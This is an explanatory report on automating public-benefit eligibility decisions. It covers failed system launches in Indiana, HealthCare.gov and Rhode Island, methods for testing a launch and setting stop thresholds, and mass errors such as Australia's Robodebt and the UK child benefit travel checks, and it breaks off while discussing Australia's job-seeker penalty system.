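# Automating public-service eligibility: failed rollouts, automatic enrolment and the need for human review

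## What does an eligibility system decide, and where can a person step in?

An eligibility system is the software, records and staff a public agency uses to decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit or service, and for how much. The ruling is called an eligibility decision. Pensions, child benefit, unemployment pay, food aid, public health insurance and hours of home care all depend on one. An adverse decision is one that denies, reduces, suspends or ends a benefit, or leaves the person owing the agency money.

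Agencies make these decisions in very large numbers. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and CHIP, its companion programme for children, covered 73.9 million people in April 2026. That month, agencies received 2.5 million applications and 5.8 million people came up for renewal, according to the *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility Operations and Enrollment Snapshot* (2026), the official count from CMS, the federal agency that oversees both programmes.

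### Why governments automate

The most obvious reason is volume, which is about to grow in the United States. *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026), based on an annual survey of state officials, reports that from January 2027, 41 states must renew coverage every six months, instead of the usual twelve, for adults who joined under the 2010 expansion of Medicaid. Offices already lack the staff for their current workload. Feeding America (2026), the national network of food banks, attributes errors in food aid payments to staff shortages, old technology and layers of rules.

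Agencies also want consistency, since two employees can read the same payslip or lease differently. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a review by two US advocacy groups, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) report that agencies' stated aims include reducing individual workers' biases, lowering costs, cutting data entry and preventing fraud. They doubt the last aim. They write that fraud by recipients is rare and makes up a small part of improper spending, while the software that looks for it has wrongly accused legitimate recipients on an immense scale.

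Another reason to automate is to pay more of the people who qualify. Many never claim because the rules are obscure, the forms are a nuisance, the expected sum is small or claiming feels shameful. *Modernising Access to Social Protection*, a study by Frey for the OECD, reports that around 34 percent of eligible French households miss out on the national minimum income in any quarter. Around 20 percent of eligible American families go without the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners through the tax system. Software that already holds people's records can prompt them to apply, fill in part of the form, or enrol them without an application.

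Governments often say that automation frees staff for difficult cases. It may, but *Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025), a survey of the EU countries and Norway, found hardly any documented evidence of what agencies did with the time and money they saved.

### One application, step by step

Dana, an invented applicant, lives with her six-year-old son in an American state. The warehouse where she works has cut her hours, and she applies for Medicaid and for SNAP, the federal food aid programme. The Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025) describes the parts of the system she will pass through. It draws on interviews that Georgetown University researchers held with 24 officials in seven states.

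Dana fills in one online form for both programmes. Software checks that the form is complete and opens a case. If she had brought a paper form to a local office, a caseworker (the employee who handles individual cases) would have typed in her answers. For food aid, a caseworker will usually also interview her.

The identity check comes next. Dana creates an account on the website, and an outside service compares her details with credit files or motor vehicle records. A caseworker usually gets involved only when that comparison fails and someone has to look at her documents.

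The system then compares what she has written with other records, a step called data matching. It checks Social Security, immigration and citizenship records, other states' benefit rolls, and the Work Number, a commercial wage database run by the credit company Equifax. Suppose Dana has correctly declared $1,500 a month, but the wage record shows $2,900 because it predates the cut in her hours. The software can detect the gap but can't determine which figure is current, so it sends her a request for recent payslips. When she uploads them, a caseworker reads them and enters the right amount.

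The facts entered about a case now go to the rules engine, software that applies the written eligibility rules. In states that expanded Medicaid, one rule admits adults with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level. Children qualify at much higher incomes, with a median state limit of 255 percent. At $1,500 a month, Dana and her son both qualify. At $2,900, only her son would qualify in a typical state, so the engine has to test each member of the household separately.

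In the American systems that the Digital Government Hub describes, the eligibility engine produces a first result, which a caseworker reviews before making the final decision. CMS found that in April 2026 states settled 66 percent of income-based Medicaid applications within a week, while 7 percent took longer than the 45 days that federal rules allow.

European agencies differ widely in how much they automate decisions, even in highly digital states. Dubois and Peroni report that in Norway, software alone granted 61 percent of parental benefits and 51 percent of old-age pensions in 2023, but only 22 percent of unemployment benefits. The share of automatic decisions on sickness benefit rose from 26 percent that year to 70 percent by December 2024. Finland's social insurance institution made about 3 percent of its 19 million decisions without any human involvement as of 2020. Where decisions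 are automatic, people mostly handle unusual cases and refusals. Norwegian caseworkers assess every denial of sickness benefit. In Germany, a clerk takes over an unemployment claim if the software would otherwise reject it or if the data conflict.

After the decision, correspondence software fills in a template and sends Dana a notice by post or online. Caseworkers can sometimes add an explanation in their own words. The system also instructs the food aid programme to pay her, and her Medicaid coverage begins. Staff normally step in at this stage only if a payment fails or her circumstances change.

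A year later the case comes up for renewal. Federal rules require the state to check existing records first, and if those show that Dana still qualifies, she is told only that her coverage continues. Otherwise she gets a form. In Missouri she would have 30 days to return it, according to KCUR (2026), a Kansas City public radio station. Brooks and colleagues report that in 44 states the system automatically closes a case on or shortly after the renewal date if no renewal information has arrived. Because a form can sit unprocessed in a mailroom or an inbox, 38 states can flag material received through any channel and hold the case open. When Dana applied, a caseworker's review came before any refusal, but her coverage may end without one.

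Dana's only remaining option is to appeal. Some systems let her start an appeal online, but a person hears it, normally an official who took no part in the original decision and can look at the payslips afresh. But Dana has to know that something went wrong, and the notice is often her only clue.

### Four kinds of automation

Eligibility software uses four different techniques, which go wrong in different ways, though people tend to call all of it AI in public debate.

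The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Programmers write the law's conditions into code, and the same facts always give the same result. These systems include assessments that produce a score, such as those that award points for needing help with bathing and then convert the total into hours of care. The danger is that a programmer who has to turn a vague phrase in a statute into an exact condition is in effect making policy, and may get it wrong.

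Data matching compares a person's case with records held elsewhere. It typically goes wrong when two accurate records describe different periods, as in Dana's case, or when a record belongs to someone else with a similar name.

Statistical scoring uses patterns in past cases to estimate how likely something is. In a 2020–2021 pilot, Finland's social insurance institution used age, sex, marital status, place of residence and benefit history to identify young people at risk of long-term dependence on income support. Other agencies score claims for signs of fraud. Scores can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person, and there may be no single line of code to correct when that happens.

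Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read documents or answer questions in ordinary prose. A model might misread a figure on Dana's payslip, or wrongly tell her that she does not need to send it. Use is still modest. Brooks and colleagues found that 22 states were using some form of AI in Medicaid in January 2026, 15 of them for eligibility and enrolment. Five used it to extract details such as income from uploaded documents, and 13 had a chatbot on their website. These counts include any tool that officials call AI, so fewer states may be using language models.

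Most of the systems that have done large-scale harm relied on fixed rules, data matching or both. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point to repeated failures of rule-based software in Medicaid, food aid and unemployment insurance. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients unlawful debt notices, matched tax records against the income that people had reported. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban still call all such systems AI because they cause similar harms: an error spreads further than one clerk's mistake, its cause is harder to find, and the person affected has more trouble contesting it. Dubois and Peroni avoid the label and describe what each system does. Their approach is better for finding faults, because a wrong rule, an outdated wage record and a poor prediction need different fixes.

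### The errors that nobody counts

A wrongful approval grants a benefit to someone who does not qualify, and a wrongful denial refuses or ends a benefit for someone who does. A procedural denial refuses or ends a benefit because paperwork is missing or the person did not reply, without any finding that the person is ineligible. It is also a wrongful denial if the person does qualify.

Auditors can find wrongful approvals by checking a sample of payments. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs food aid nationally, reported a payment error rate of 10.62 percent for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined (USDA, 2026). A household that an agency wrongly turns away receives no payment to sample. It may assume the refusal was right, or give up, and then it disappears from the rolls.

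The department has a separate measure for refusals, and states also report it separately, as the New Mexico Health Care Authority does in its *SNAP Performance Report*. In the 2023 fiscal year, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service found faults in 44.5 percent of the cases in which a state had denied, ended or suspended food aid. These faults include late action, unclear notices and departures from procedure, as well as wrong decisions. Because any of the first three can accompany a correct refusal, the figure is not an estimate of wrongful denials.

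CMS reports that 15 percent of the people due for Medicaid renewal in April 2026 lost coverage for procedural reasons, and 5 percent because the state found them ineligible. With 5.8 million renewals that month, about 870,000 people lost coverage for procedural reasons. The *Medicaid/CHIP Monthly Enrollment Tracker* from KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that many people who lose coverage over paperwork may still be eligible. Others have moved away, found insurance through a job or started to earn too much, as Kiowa County Press' *Indiana’s Medicaid enrollment decline could be harbinger of US future* cautions about similar figures from Indiana. The closure data don't show who is still eligible, and the agency has no routine reason to ask.

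### Where a person can step in

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as with Dana's first application. With a human on the loop, the system decides, and a person monitors it and can intervene, as when a state lets software close cases at renewal while staff watch the totals. A single benefit can combine the two. In Norway's sickness benefit, software grants many claims and a caseworker looks at every refusal.

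A caseworker in the loop may see a finished result and choose to keep or change it, or may treat the software's output as one piece of evidence among others. The first approach is quicker but leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that welfare software detect cases outside its criteria, such as a conflict between declared and recorded income, and pass them to a person. Designers have to build this handover into the software.

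An override is a human decision that replaces the system's result in a single case. The EDPS, drawing on earlier research, lists four conditions for it: a technical means to intervene, the information needed to judge the result, real authority to depart from it, and an intention to protect the people affected. A caseworker who sees only the word "ineligible", or whose manager counts closed cases, has the technical means but does not meet all the other conditions.

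Even a well-supported override corrects only Dana's case. The rule in the engine stays the same, so the next applicant with the same circumstances can get the same wrong result. Changing the rule means changing the software, and in many states an outside vendor does that. One state told the Digital Government Hub that it had wanted its own policy staff to make such changes, but that federal funding conditions had led it to buy an engine only its contractors could update. A caseworker there who finds the same mistake in twenty files can correct each file, but has to persuade someone else to fix the program.

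## Why do new eligibility systems fail at launch, and how can a launch be tested?

In the weeks after a new eligibility system goes live, staff may face hundreds of faults at once, on screens they barely know, while people queue for food aid. These problems are unusually well documented for three American launches, because auditors or courts later examined each one in detail.

### Indiana, 2006 to 2009

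Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system the worst in America. In late 2004 officials under him began planning to replace visits to a county office with a website and call centres. Staff at central sites would decide cases from scanned documents, and applicants would no longer have to meet a caseworker. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partner companies. It ended the contract less than three years later, and the state and IBM sued each other. Much of what follows comes from the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016).

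Indiana's new system started in 12 counties, and problems appeared immediately. The call centre struggled, applications and renewals ran late, and staff did not follow procedures. The state approved expansion anyway, and the system eventually covered 59 of the state's 92 counties. Demand then rose sharply as the unemployment rate more than doubled in the recession, floods struck in 2008, and a new state health plan for uninsured people drew far more applications than officials had forecast.

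Officials kept praising the project, and in October 2008 the head of the division in charge rated IBM mostly nine or ten out of ten. Five months later the state sent IBM a list of 36 faults, including long waits, misfiled scans, incomplete data and letters that never reached clients. CMS, which had also been receiving complaints, wrote that Indiana was reportedly wrongly dropping people from coverage and refusing others without properly notifying them of their right to appeal.

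The judgment contains no count of the people who lost benefits or of the county staff whose work moved to the new centres. The contract also put off measuring errors until every county had switched, when IBM's accuracy targets would take effect. The switch was never completed.

In September 2009 the state adopted what the parties called Plan B. It returned eligibility decisions to local offices, where clients could again talk to staff face to face, but kept much of the new technology. The state had paid IBM more than $437 million.

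The dispute over payment lasted another decade. In 2012 the trial judge said that neither side deserved to win, according to Law360 (2012), a legal news service, but he ruled for IBM and left the state owing it $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned his main finding in 2016. The trial court then awarded the state $128 million, including $125 million in direct damages, and credited IBM with $49.5 million in fees, according to the Indiana Supreme Court (2019), which upheld the result. Justice Slaughter dissented in part, objecting that the court was accepting a premise that Plan B, although it cost more, was essentially the same as the approach in the contract.

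### HealthCare.gov, 2013

HealthCare.gov opened on 1 October 2013 for residents of 36 states to check whether they qualified for Medicaid or help with insurance premiums, and to choose a private plan. CMS had no earlier system to replace. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors to find out why the launch failed.

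The HHS Office of Inspector General found in a separate study that CMS had split the work into 60 contracts across 33 companies. Nobody was clearly in charge of making the parts fit together. Between July 2011 and July 2013 CMS received 18 detailed written warnings. One set of critical reports went only to technical staff and another only to senior officials. In July 2013 the component for creating accounts, an early and fairly simple part of the system, arrived late with 105 defects. Two months before the launch CMS moved 60 people from other work to help the 51 already on the project.

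To save time, the team dropped features, including a tool for looking at plans before applying. The company that built the log-in system had expected that tool to keep many visitors from needing to log in. Components arrived so late that nobody tested the whole path from opening an account to choosing a plan. CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff believed the law required the site to open on 1 October, but it required only that coverage begin by 1 January.

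On the first day 250,000 people were on the site at once, five times the forecast. It began to fail within two hours, and six people managed to apply and select a plan. The software also contributed to the failure, making more than a hundred database requests for some operations that needed one or two. A federal government shutdown began the same morning and cut key CMS offices to about a third of their staff for 16 days.

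CMS had no former caseworkers to recall, so it fell back on telephones and paper. It added thousands of call-centre operators, who could help people apply without the website. About a quarter of the outside helpers spent more than two hours on each applicant. Engineers from technology firms joined the contractors and CMS staff, and most of them moved into one command centre. The site worked 42 percent of the time in early November and more than 90 percent by the end of the month. By the close of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had selected a plan.

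The eligibility system behind the website took longer. In February 2014 CMS still could not resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million inconsistencies, cases where an applicant's income, citizenship or other details failed to match federal records. Dana's caseworker was resolving an inconsistency of this kind when she read the payslips. CMS did not yet have software to do this, so it stored the documents applicants sent in. It also tracked paid enrolments and paid insurers through a manual process, which auditors later found lacked effective checks for payment errors.

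CMS's estimate for the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014. Some of the increase was for added work, so it does not measure the cost of repairs alone. But CMS had agreed to cover its main software contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, so it also paid the company to fix its own defects.

### Rhode Island, 2016

On 13 September 2016 Rhode Island launched RIBridges, a single system for Medicaid, food aid, cash assistance, child care subsidies, state payments to elderly and disabled people, and its health insurance marketplace. It replaced a mix of software that was mostly more than 30 years old and served an estimated 318,000 people, according to Government Technology's *Federal Regulators Warned RI Not to Launch United Health Infrastructure Project*. The contractor was Deloitte, a consulting firm that builds such systems for several states.

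Combined systems are now common. The Digital Government Hub cites a count of 35 states with a joint application for at least three programmes. These systems spare people repeated forms, but a bad launch can disrupt every benefit a family receives.

In slides from October 2015, the State of Rhode Island (2015) said its eligibility portal did more than other states' systems and cost less. The Rhode Island Office of the Auditor General's *UHIP/RIBridges and HealthSource RI Project Costs* (2017) later concluded that officials had used estimated savings to defend the project's rising cost. The Public's Radio reported that, around the launch, the Department of Human Services sent layoff notices to 70 social workers who helped people get food stamps, Medicaid and other aid. Fifteen eventually lost their jobs, according to ABC6's *UHIP*.

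The state had already postponed the launch by a year. In June 2016 the State of Rhode Island (2016) announced another 60 days for training, testing and a pilot that federal officials had recommended. But on 2 September Kurt Messner, a regional administrator at the federal food aid agency, wrote that the system had serious defects, that staff were not ready and that the state had no defined process for conflicting data. He warned that going live without a "live pilot" was against the agency's best advice and that the state would proceed "at its own risk". Deloitte was marking every major function green in its reports at the time.

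After the launch, payments went wrong as well as applications. The state had trouble making about 29,000 deposits of a $39.92 monthly supplement for aged, blind and disabled people. Some food aid cards stayed empty at the start of October, and waits at one regional office reached four to five hours. The child care portal did not work at all, and errors in the long-term care software delayed payments to nursing homes, according to the State of Rhode Island's *UHIP Report*. All 318,000 people in the system were exposed to such faults, though many probably noticed nothing.

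The system also paid people it should not have. The Auditor General found that the system could not reliably remove ineligible people, so caseloads grew. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the office later identified $11.6 million in Medicaid payments for 1,063 people who had died. In 2018, according to The Public's Radio, federal officials listed more than two dozen remaining problems, including households that had wrongly lost food aid and ineligible households that were receiving it.

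Rhode Island needed more staff to make up for the software's problems. In December 2016 Governor Gina Raimondo ordered the department to hire 35 more staff, opened two more offices on Saturdays and sent in managers from other agencies, according to the State of Rhode Island's *Raimondo Directs Additional Actions to Improve UHIP-Related Services*. Two months later the state's own assessment called the layoffs a mistake, and the department planned to recall some of the laid-off workers. Deloitte added more than 130 people. The backlog of non-medical applications fell from 5,500 in March 2017 to about 2,800 that spring, according to the State of Rhode Island's *Governor Raimondo Secures $27 Million Credit from Deloitte*. Under an agreement with civil liberties lawyers over late food aid, the state also promised to write to people who had applied since August 2016 and encourage them to contact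 it.

By April 2017 the whole project, including the insurance marketplace, had cost $407 million, and a year later The Public's Radio put the system's cost at about $492 million. These totals include construction and operation as well as repair. *Rhode Island still unsure how much it will get*, a press report, says Deloitte eventually agreed to pay $50 million in compensation in addition to the $27 million credit.

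### Which causes do the launches share?

A fixed launch date did the most damage at HealthCare.gov, where the team sacrificed testing to meet it. Fixed dates explain less of what went wrong in Indiana and Rhode Island. Indiana's timetable was only preliminary, and the state and its contractor suspended the expansion during the floods. Rhode Island postponed twice and still launched a system that the state's own assessment called broken. Extra time helps if staff use it to find faults and someone is willing to postpone again when serious ones remain.

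HealthCare.gov and Rhode Island both switched everyone at once, so every fault affected the whole population immediately. Indiana launched in stages, as critics of such launches usually recommend, starting with 12 counties. The state saw the system fail there but still extended it to 47 more.

Poor testing is well documented in two of the cases. HealthCare.gov never had a full end-to-end test. Rhode Island's staff tried out their system before launch, and the Auditor General could not tell why they had missed so many faults. *Monthly IV&V Assessment* (Riippi, 2016) partly explains this. Riippi, who worked for a firm that Rhode Island paid to check the project independently, found that some faults in the live system were identical to ones that Deloitte had already fixed during testing and a limited pilot. Deloitte had not carried all the fixes over to the live version, so the state had in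 effect launched a different version of the software from the one staff had tested.

Rhode Island counted on needing fewer caseworkers before its new software worked, and Raimondo later said the state had underestimated how many people the technology would need. The loss of 15 workers helps explain why the offices coped so badly after the launch, but not why food aid cards were empty or the child care portal failed. In Indiana, the contract aimed partly to cut administrative costs, and the new system was designed to work without local caseworkers. HealthCare.gov failed without any such cuts, so they are not necessary for a bad launch, but they make it harder to recover from one.

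In all three cases someone in authority knew about serious problems and went ahead, though not simply out of recklessness. CMS officials had seen other large projects look very bad shortly before launch and turn out fine. In Rhode Island the summaries were misleading. Riippi's firm rated the risk to quality as low until the month of the launch, although the Auditor General credits the same firm with repeated warnings. These accounts can both be true if the warnings were in the detailed findings and managers read only the ratings. A count of wrong decisions is harder to misread than a coloured status report, especially if everyone has agreed in advance which count will stop the launch.

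### Rerunning closed cases

Parallel running means putting the same cases through the old process and the new one and comparing the results. It is safest with cases that caseworkers have already decided, because nobody's benefit depends on the outcome. The agency draws a random sample from the past year, enters the original facts into the new system, and compares its decision, amount and notice with those on file. An experienced caseworker then reviews every disagreement, preferably without knowing which result came from which process, since the original decision may be wrong.

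Suppose the sample includes Dana's application, which a caseworker approved after reading her payslips. If the new system refuses her, a tester can trace the refusal to the outdated wage record and find that the software ignores corrected figures. Fixing that fault also prevents wrongful refusals for other applicants whose hours have recently changed.

Both systems may contain the same misreading of the law, so policy specialists should also check some of the cases on which they agree. Rerunning closed cases does not test the website or the mailroom, and it leaves out people who gave up halfway through the form. It would not have prevented HealthCare.gov's first-day failure. Testers of that site needed to take invented applicants through the whole process, from opening an account to enrolling, and to simulate traffic well above the forecast.

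Federal rules required Rhode Island to check samples of eligibility decisions while it was building the system. The Auditor General found that the state did not do so in time, partly because Deloitte had to extract more data for many of the cases. The Auditor General called this a lost opportunity to find out which functions were failing. Agencies can avoid that delay by requiring access to case data in the contract.

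### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose an agency reruns 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no wrongful denials. If the software wrongly denies a share *p* of all cases, the chance that a single random case is not wrongly denied is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* cases is wrongly denied is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that wrongly denies 1 percent of all cases would therefore pass this test with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

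The "rule of three" is a shortcut based on the same reasoning. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test, set the chance of seeing no errors to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If *n* random cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is therefore about 3/*n* at 95 percent confidence.

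If a test of 300 cases finds no wrongful denials, the upper limit on the wrongful denial rate is 1 percent, or 10,000 in a million decisions. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 10,000. To lower the limit to 1,000 in a million, the agency would need 3,000 cases with no wrongful denials, and to lower it to 100 it would need 30,000. A single wrongful denial among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

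Only people who qualify can be wrongly denied, so the agency should also calculate the limit for them. If 200 of the 300 people qualify, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 percent of qualified applicants.

All of this assumes that the agency picked its cases at random. Test cases that programmers write themselves tend to be simpler than real ones, with one steady job and complete records. Suppose that one applicant in ten has complicated circumstances, such as irregular wages or a child who lives in two homes, and that the software wrongly denies 10 percent of this group and nobody else. The overall error rate is then 1 percent. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 complicated cases and expose the fault 95 percent of the time. A hand-written set of 300 with only three complicated cases would miss it 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and a set with none would always miss it. The programmers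 could truthfully report no errors in 300 cases, even though the software would wrongly deny 10,000 of every million applicants.

The remedy is to sample difficult groups separately. If 300 random cases from the complicated tenth contain no errors, the upper limit on that group's error rate is 1 percent too. Programmers also need fresh cases after each round of repairs, because software adjusted until it passes a known set of cases may still fail on others.

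### Pilots and soft launches

A pilot in a few counties tests the system with real applicants, post and telephone calls, and with staff who have had only the planned training, none of which a test on closed cases covers. A pilot can make the system look better than it is if the vendor sends its best people or the agency chooses only well-run offices. A fair pilot includes a busy city office and a normal level of support.

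A state can estimate how much of a delay comes from its new system by comparing the counties that have switched with those that have not. In court, IBM cited the recession as one reason for its delays in Indiana. The Indiana Supreme Court held that under the contract this was no excuse, but a state deciding whether to expand still needs to separate the effects of the recession from those of the new system. Indiana had 33 counties on the old process, and they were in the same recession. In a hypothetical case where late applications rose by 5 percentage points in those counties and by 20 in the counties that had switched, the new system would probably account for about 15 points, provided the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand.

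In a soft launch, the new system works on real cases but temporarily cannot deny or end benefits. It can approve applications, but it sends every proposed refusal or closure to a caseworker, who decides. The agency learns how many of the proposed denials are wrong before they hurt anyone, but it has to accept some wrongful approvals and a lot of review work. If 1,000 applications arrive each week, the software proposes to refuse 300, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 150 hours a week, or about four full-time caseworkers. A soft launch will be difficult for an agency that has already laid off the caseworkers it needs for these reviews.

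Blocking denials does not protect people whose payments fail without anyone deciding to refuse them, as happened to the 29,000 people in Rhode Island who did not receive their supplement. Staff can look for such faults by producing a trial payment file a few days early and comparing it with the previous month's. Before payday, they need to check anyone who is missing from the new file or whose amount has changed without a recorded reason.

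### When to stop, and how to go back

A stop threshold is a figure, agreed before launch, at which the agency halts the expansion or stops the system from issuing adverse decisions. Rhode Island had no such threshold. Riippi found in the month of the launch that the state and Deloitte had not yet set performance indicators to show whether the system was becoming stable.

A threshold for denials has to allow for chance variation. Suppose a pilot county normally denies 20 percent of applications. Among the next 1,000, it should expect about 200 denials, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or roughly 13. A threshold of 240 is about three standard deviations above normal, so chance alone would rarely trigger it. If the new system raised the true rate to 25 percent, the county would reach 240 about three times in four. Procedural denials need a separate threshold, since a broken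 upload page or a pile of unopened post will show up there first. An unexplained fall in closures also deserves attention, as the growth in Rhode Island's caseload showed.

Backlogs are easier to predict. If 1,000 applications arrive each week and staff finish 900, the queue grows by 100 a week. At 900 a week, a new applicant who joins a queue of about 5,800 will wait 45 days, the federal limit for most Medicaid applications. Because new staff take time to train, the agency should stop adding counties long before then, perhaps when the queue reaches two weeks' work. A named official outside the project team should make that decision. At HealthCare.gov, the main contractor never formally asked for a delay because it assumed that CMS would refuse after the White House had publicly committed to the date.

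Stopping a launch is of little use if the old process is gone. Federal officials had urged Rhode Island to prepare a better back-up plan, according to The Public's Radio. After the launch, a taxpayer advocate complained in GoLocalProv's *Raimondo's UHIP "Decisiveness" Four Months Too Late* that the state had turned off the old system before making sure the new one worked. To be able to switch back, an agency has to maintain the old software for a set period, copy new cases into it, keep enough people who know how to use it, and rehearse the return. This costs money and reduces the savings that may have justified the project. It also gets harder with time, as records accumulate in the new format and experienced staff leave.

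CMS had no old system to return to, so after the failed launch it hired separate teams to build replacements for the log-in system, the application form and the plan comparison tool. For the second enrolment period, it cut about half the features managers had asked for and ran practice drills for its staff. It also banned code changes, except to fix faults found in testing, after 7 October 2014, more than five weeks before the site reopened on 15 November.

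## How does one automated error reach thousands of people?

The bad launches in Indiana and Rhode Island were easy to notice because they caused long queues and left payment cards empty. Other eligibility systems have repeated a single mistake in many cases, sometimes for years, with far less visible trouble. These mistakes happened because the agency misunderstood what a record meant, the code did not match the law, or the agency treated an unanswered letter as proof of guilt.

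### Robodebt: a year's income in 26 equal parts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment falls as they earn more. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payment agency Centrelink, began comparing those reports with tax office records to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the department's Robodebt scheme divided a person's income for the year by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight. If that figure did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

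The average is accurate for someone on the same wage all year. But many people claim income support because their work is irregular or has just ended. Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 16 on benefit with no income. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by half of any income above A$150 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefit, so she was entitled to all of it. The averaging method gives a different answer:

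- Her income for the year is 10 × A$1,500, or A$15,000.
- Spread over 26 fortnights, that is about A$577 each.
- At that income her benefit should have been lower by (A$577 − A$150) ÷ 2, or about A$213 a fortnight.
- Over 16 fortnights on benefit, she appears to owe about A$3,415.

Every figure in this calculation was correct, including what she told Centrelink and what her employer reported. The false debt comes entirely from moving her wages into fortnights when she had no job. If she had earned the same A$15,000 over 20 fortnights and claimed benefit for only six, the false debt would have been about A$1,281.

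Averaging can also understate a real overpayment. Someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$1,000 every second fortnight should lose A$425 in each fortnight of work. Averaging treats this as earnings of A$500 every fortnight and reduces the benefit by A$175 each time, or A$350 over two fortnights. If that person had declared nothing, the department would have claimed back A$75 too little for every two fortnights, so even an official who cared only about recovering money had reason to distrust the method.

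The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the Commission's 2023 report, which called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. Recipients borrowed money, used credit cards or drew down their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, mothers told the Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

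Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, while the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'* puts the number with unlawful debts at 416,000. The government had to repay A$751 million to at least 381,000 people and cancel debts worth A$1.76 billion. Ministers had expected the scheme to raise A$1.7 billion, but Eureka Street, an Australian magazine, reports that it cost A$565.2 million before the latest settlement.

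Some recipients really had been overpaid, but averaging could not distinguish them from people who had been wrongly charged. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) has a separate category for people whose debt, recalculated without relying only on averages, was at least as much as the government had collected from them.

Compensation has taken two rounds. A class action settled in 2020, and about A$112 million reached recipients in 2022. Two years later, two recipients asked the court to reopen the case because their lawyers had not seen important evidence that later emerged at the Royal Commission. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports that this evidence included attempts by officials to mislead investigations into the scheme.

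The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. It is worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, and the government admitted no liability. About 125,000 people have registered. The notice proposed paying A$71.25 million of the compensation to the company that financed the case, which would leave an average of roughly A$3,200 each. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027. Recipients who want their losses assessed individually will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September 2026 ministers announced a law to exempt the money from tax and from benefit income tests, which could otherwise have reduced some people's benefits.

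### Child benefit and the missing return flight

British families can normally keep child benefit for up to eight weeks while abroad. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, used Home Office travel records to look for families who had left and not come back. In a trial of the method, 46 percent of the families it flagged were wrongly suspected.

HMRC extended the checks nationally in 2025 and stopped payments to about 23,500 families. Many of the mistakes had simple causes. A family from Northern Ireland could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border with no passport control, so the records showed a departure but no return. Other parents had booked a trip but never taken it.

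If the trial's error rate had held across the country, nearly 11,000 of the 23,500 families would have wrongly lost their payments. The true rate could have been lower, because Northern Ireland's travel routes are unusual, or higher, because HMRC dropped a safeguard from the rollout to speed up the process. During the trial, it had compared flagged families with payroll records, which can show that a parent is still working in Britain. After complaints, HMRC apologised, restored the payroll check and said it would give families a month to reply before stopping their payments.

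Robodebt's designers could have found their mistake by checking the calculation by hand against one casual worker's payslips. HMRC had a better test, a trial with real families, and its result of 46 percent would have exceeded any sensible threshold for halting the programme. The records were still useful for deciding which families to ask about their travel, but they were not good enough to justify stopping payments before asking.

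### When the law changed and the software did not

Most Australians who claim income support while looking for work must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has tracked these tasks and penalised people who miss them. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations oversees the system, and Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, decides the financial penalties.

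The penalties build up gradually. A private employment provider records a demerit when someone misses a task without a valid reason. After five demerits and two checks on whether the tasks are within the person's abilities, the job seeker enters what officials call the Penalty Zone. The first failure there without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment, the second costs two weeks' payment, and the third ends the payment. The person must then reapply and wait four weeks for money.

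Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure had to cancel the payment. Parliament then replaced "must" with "may" in the relevant section of the law, so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. For example, someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might have no reasonable excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

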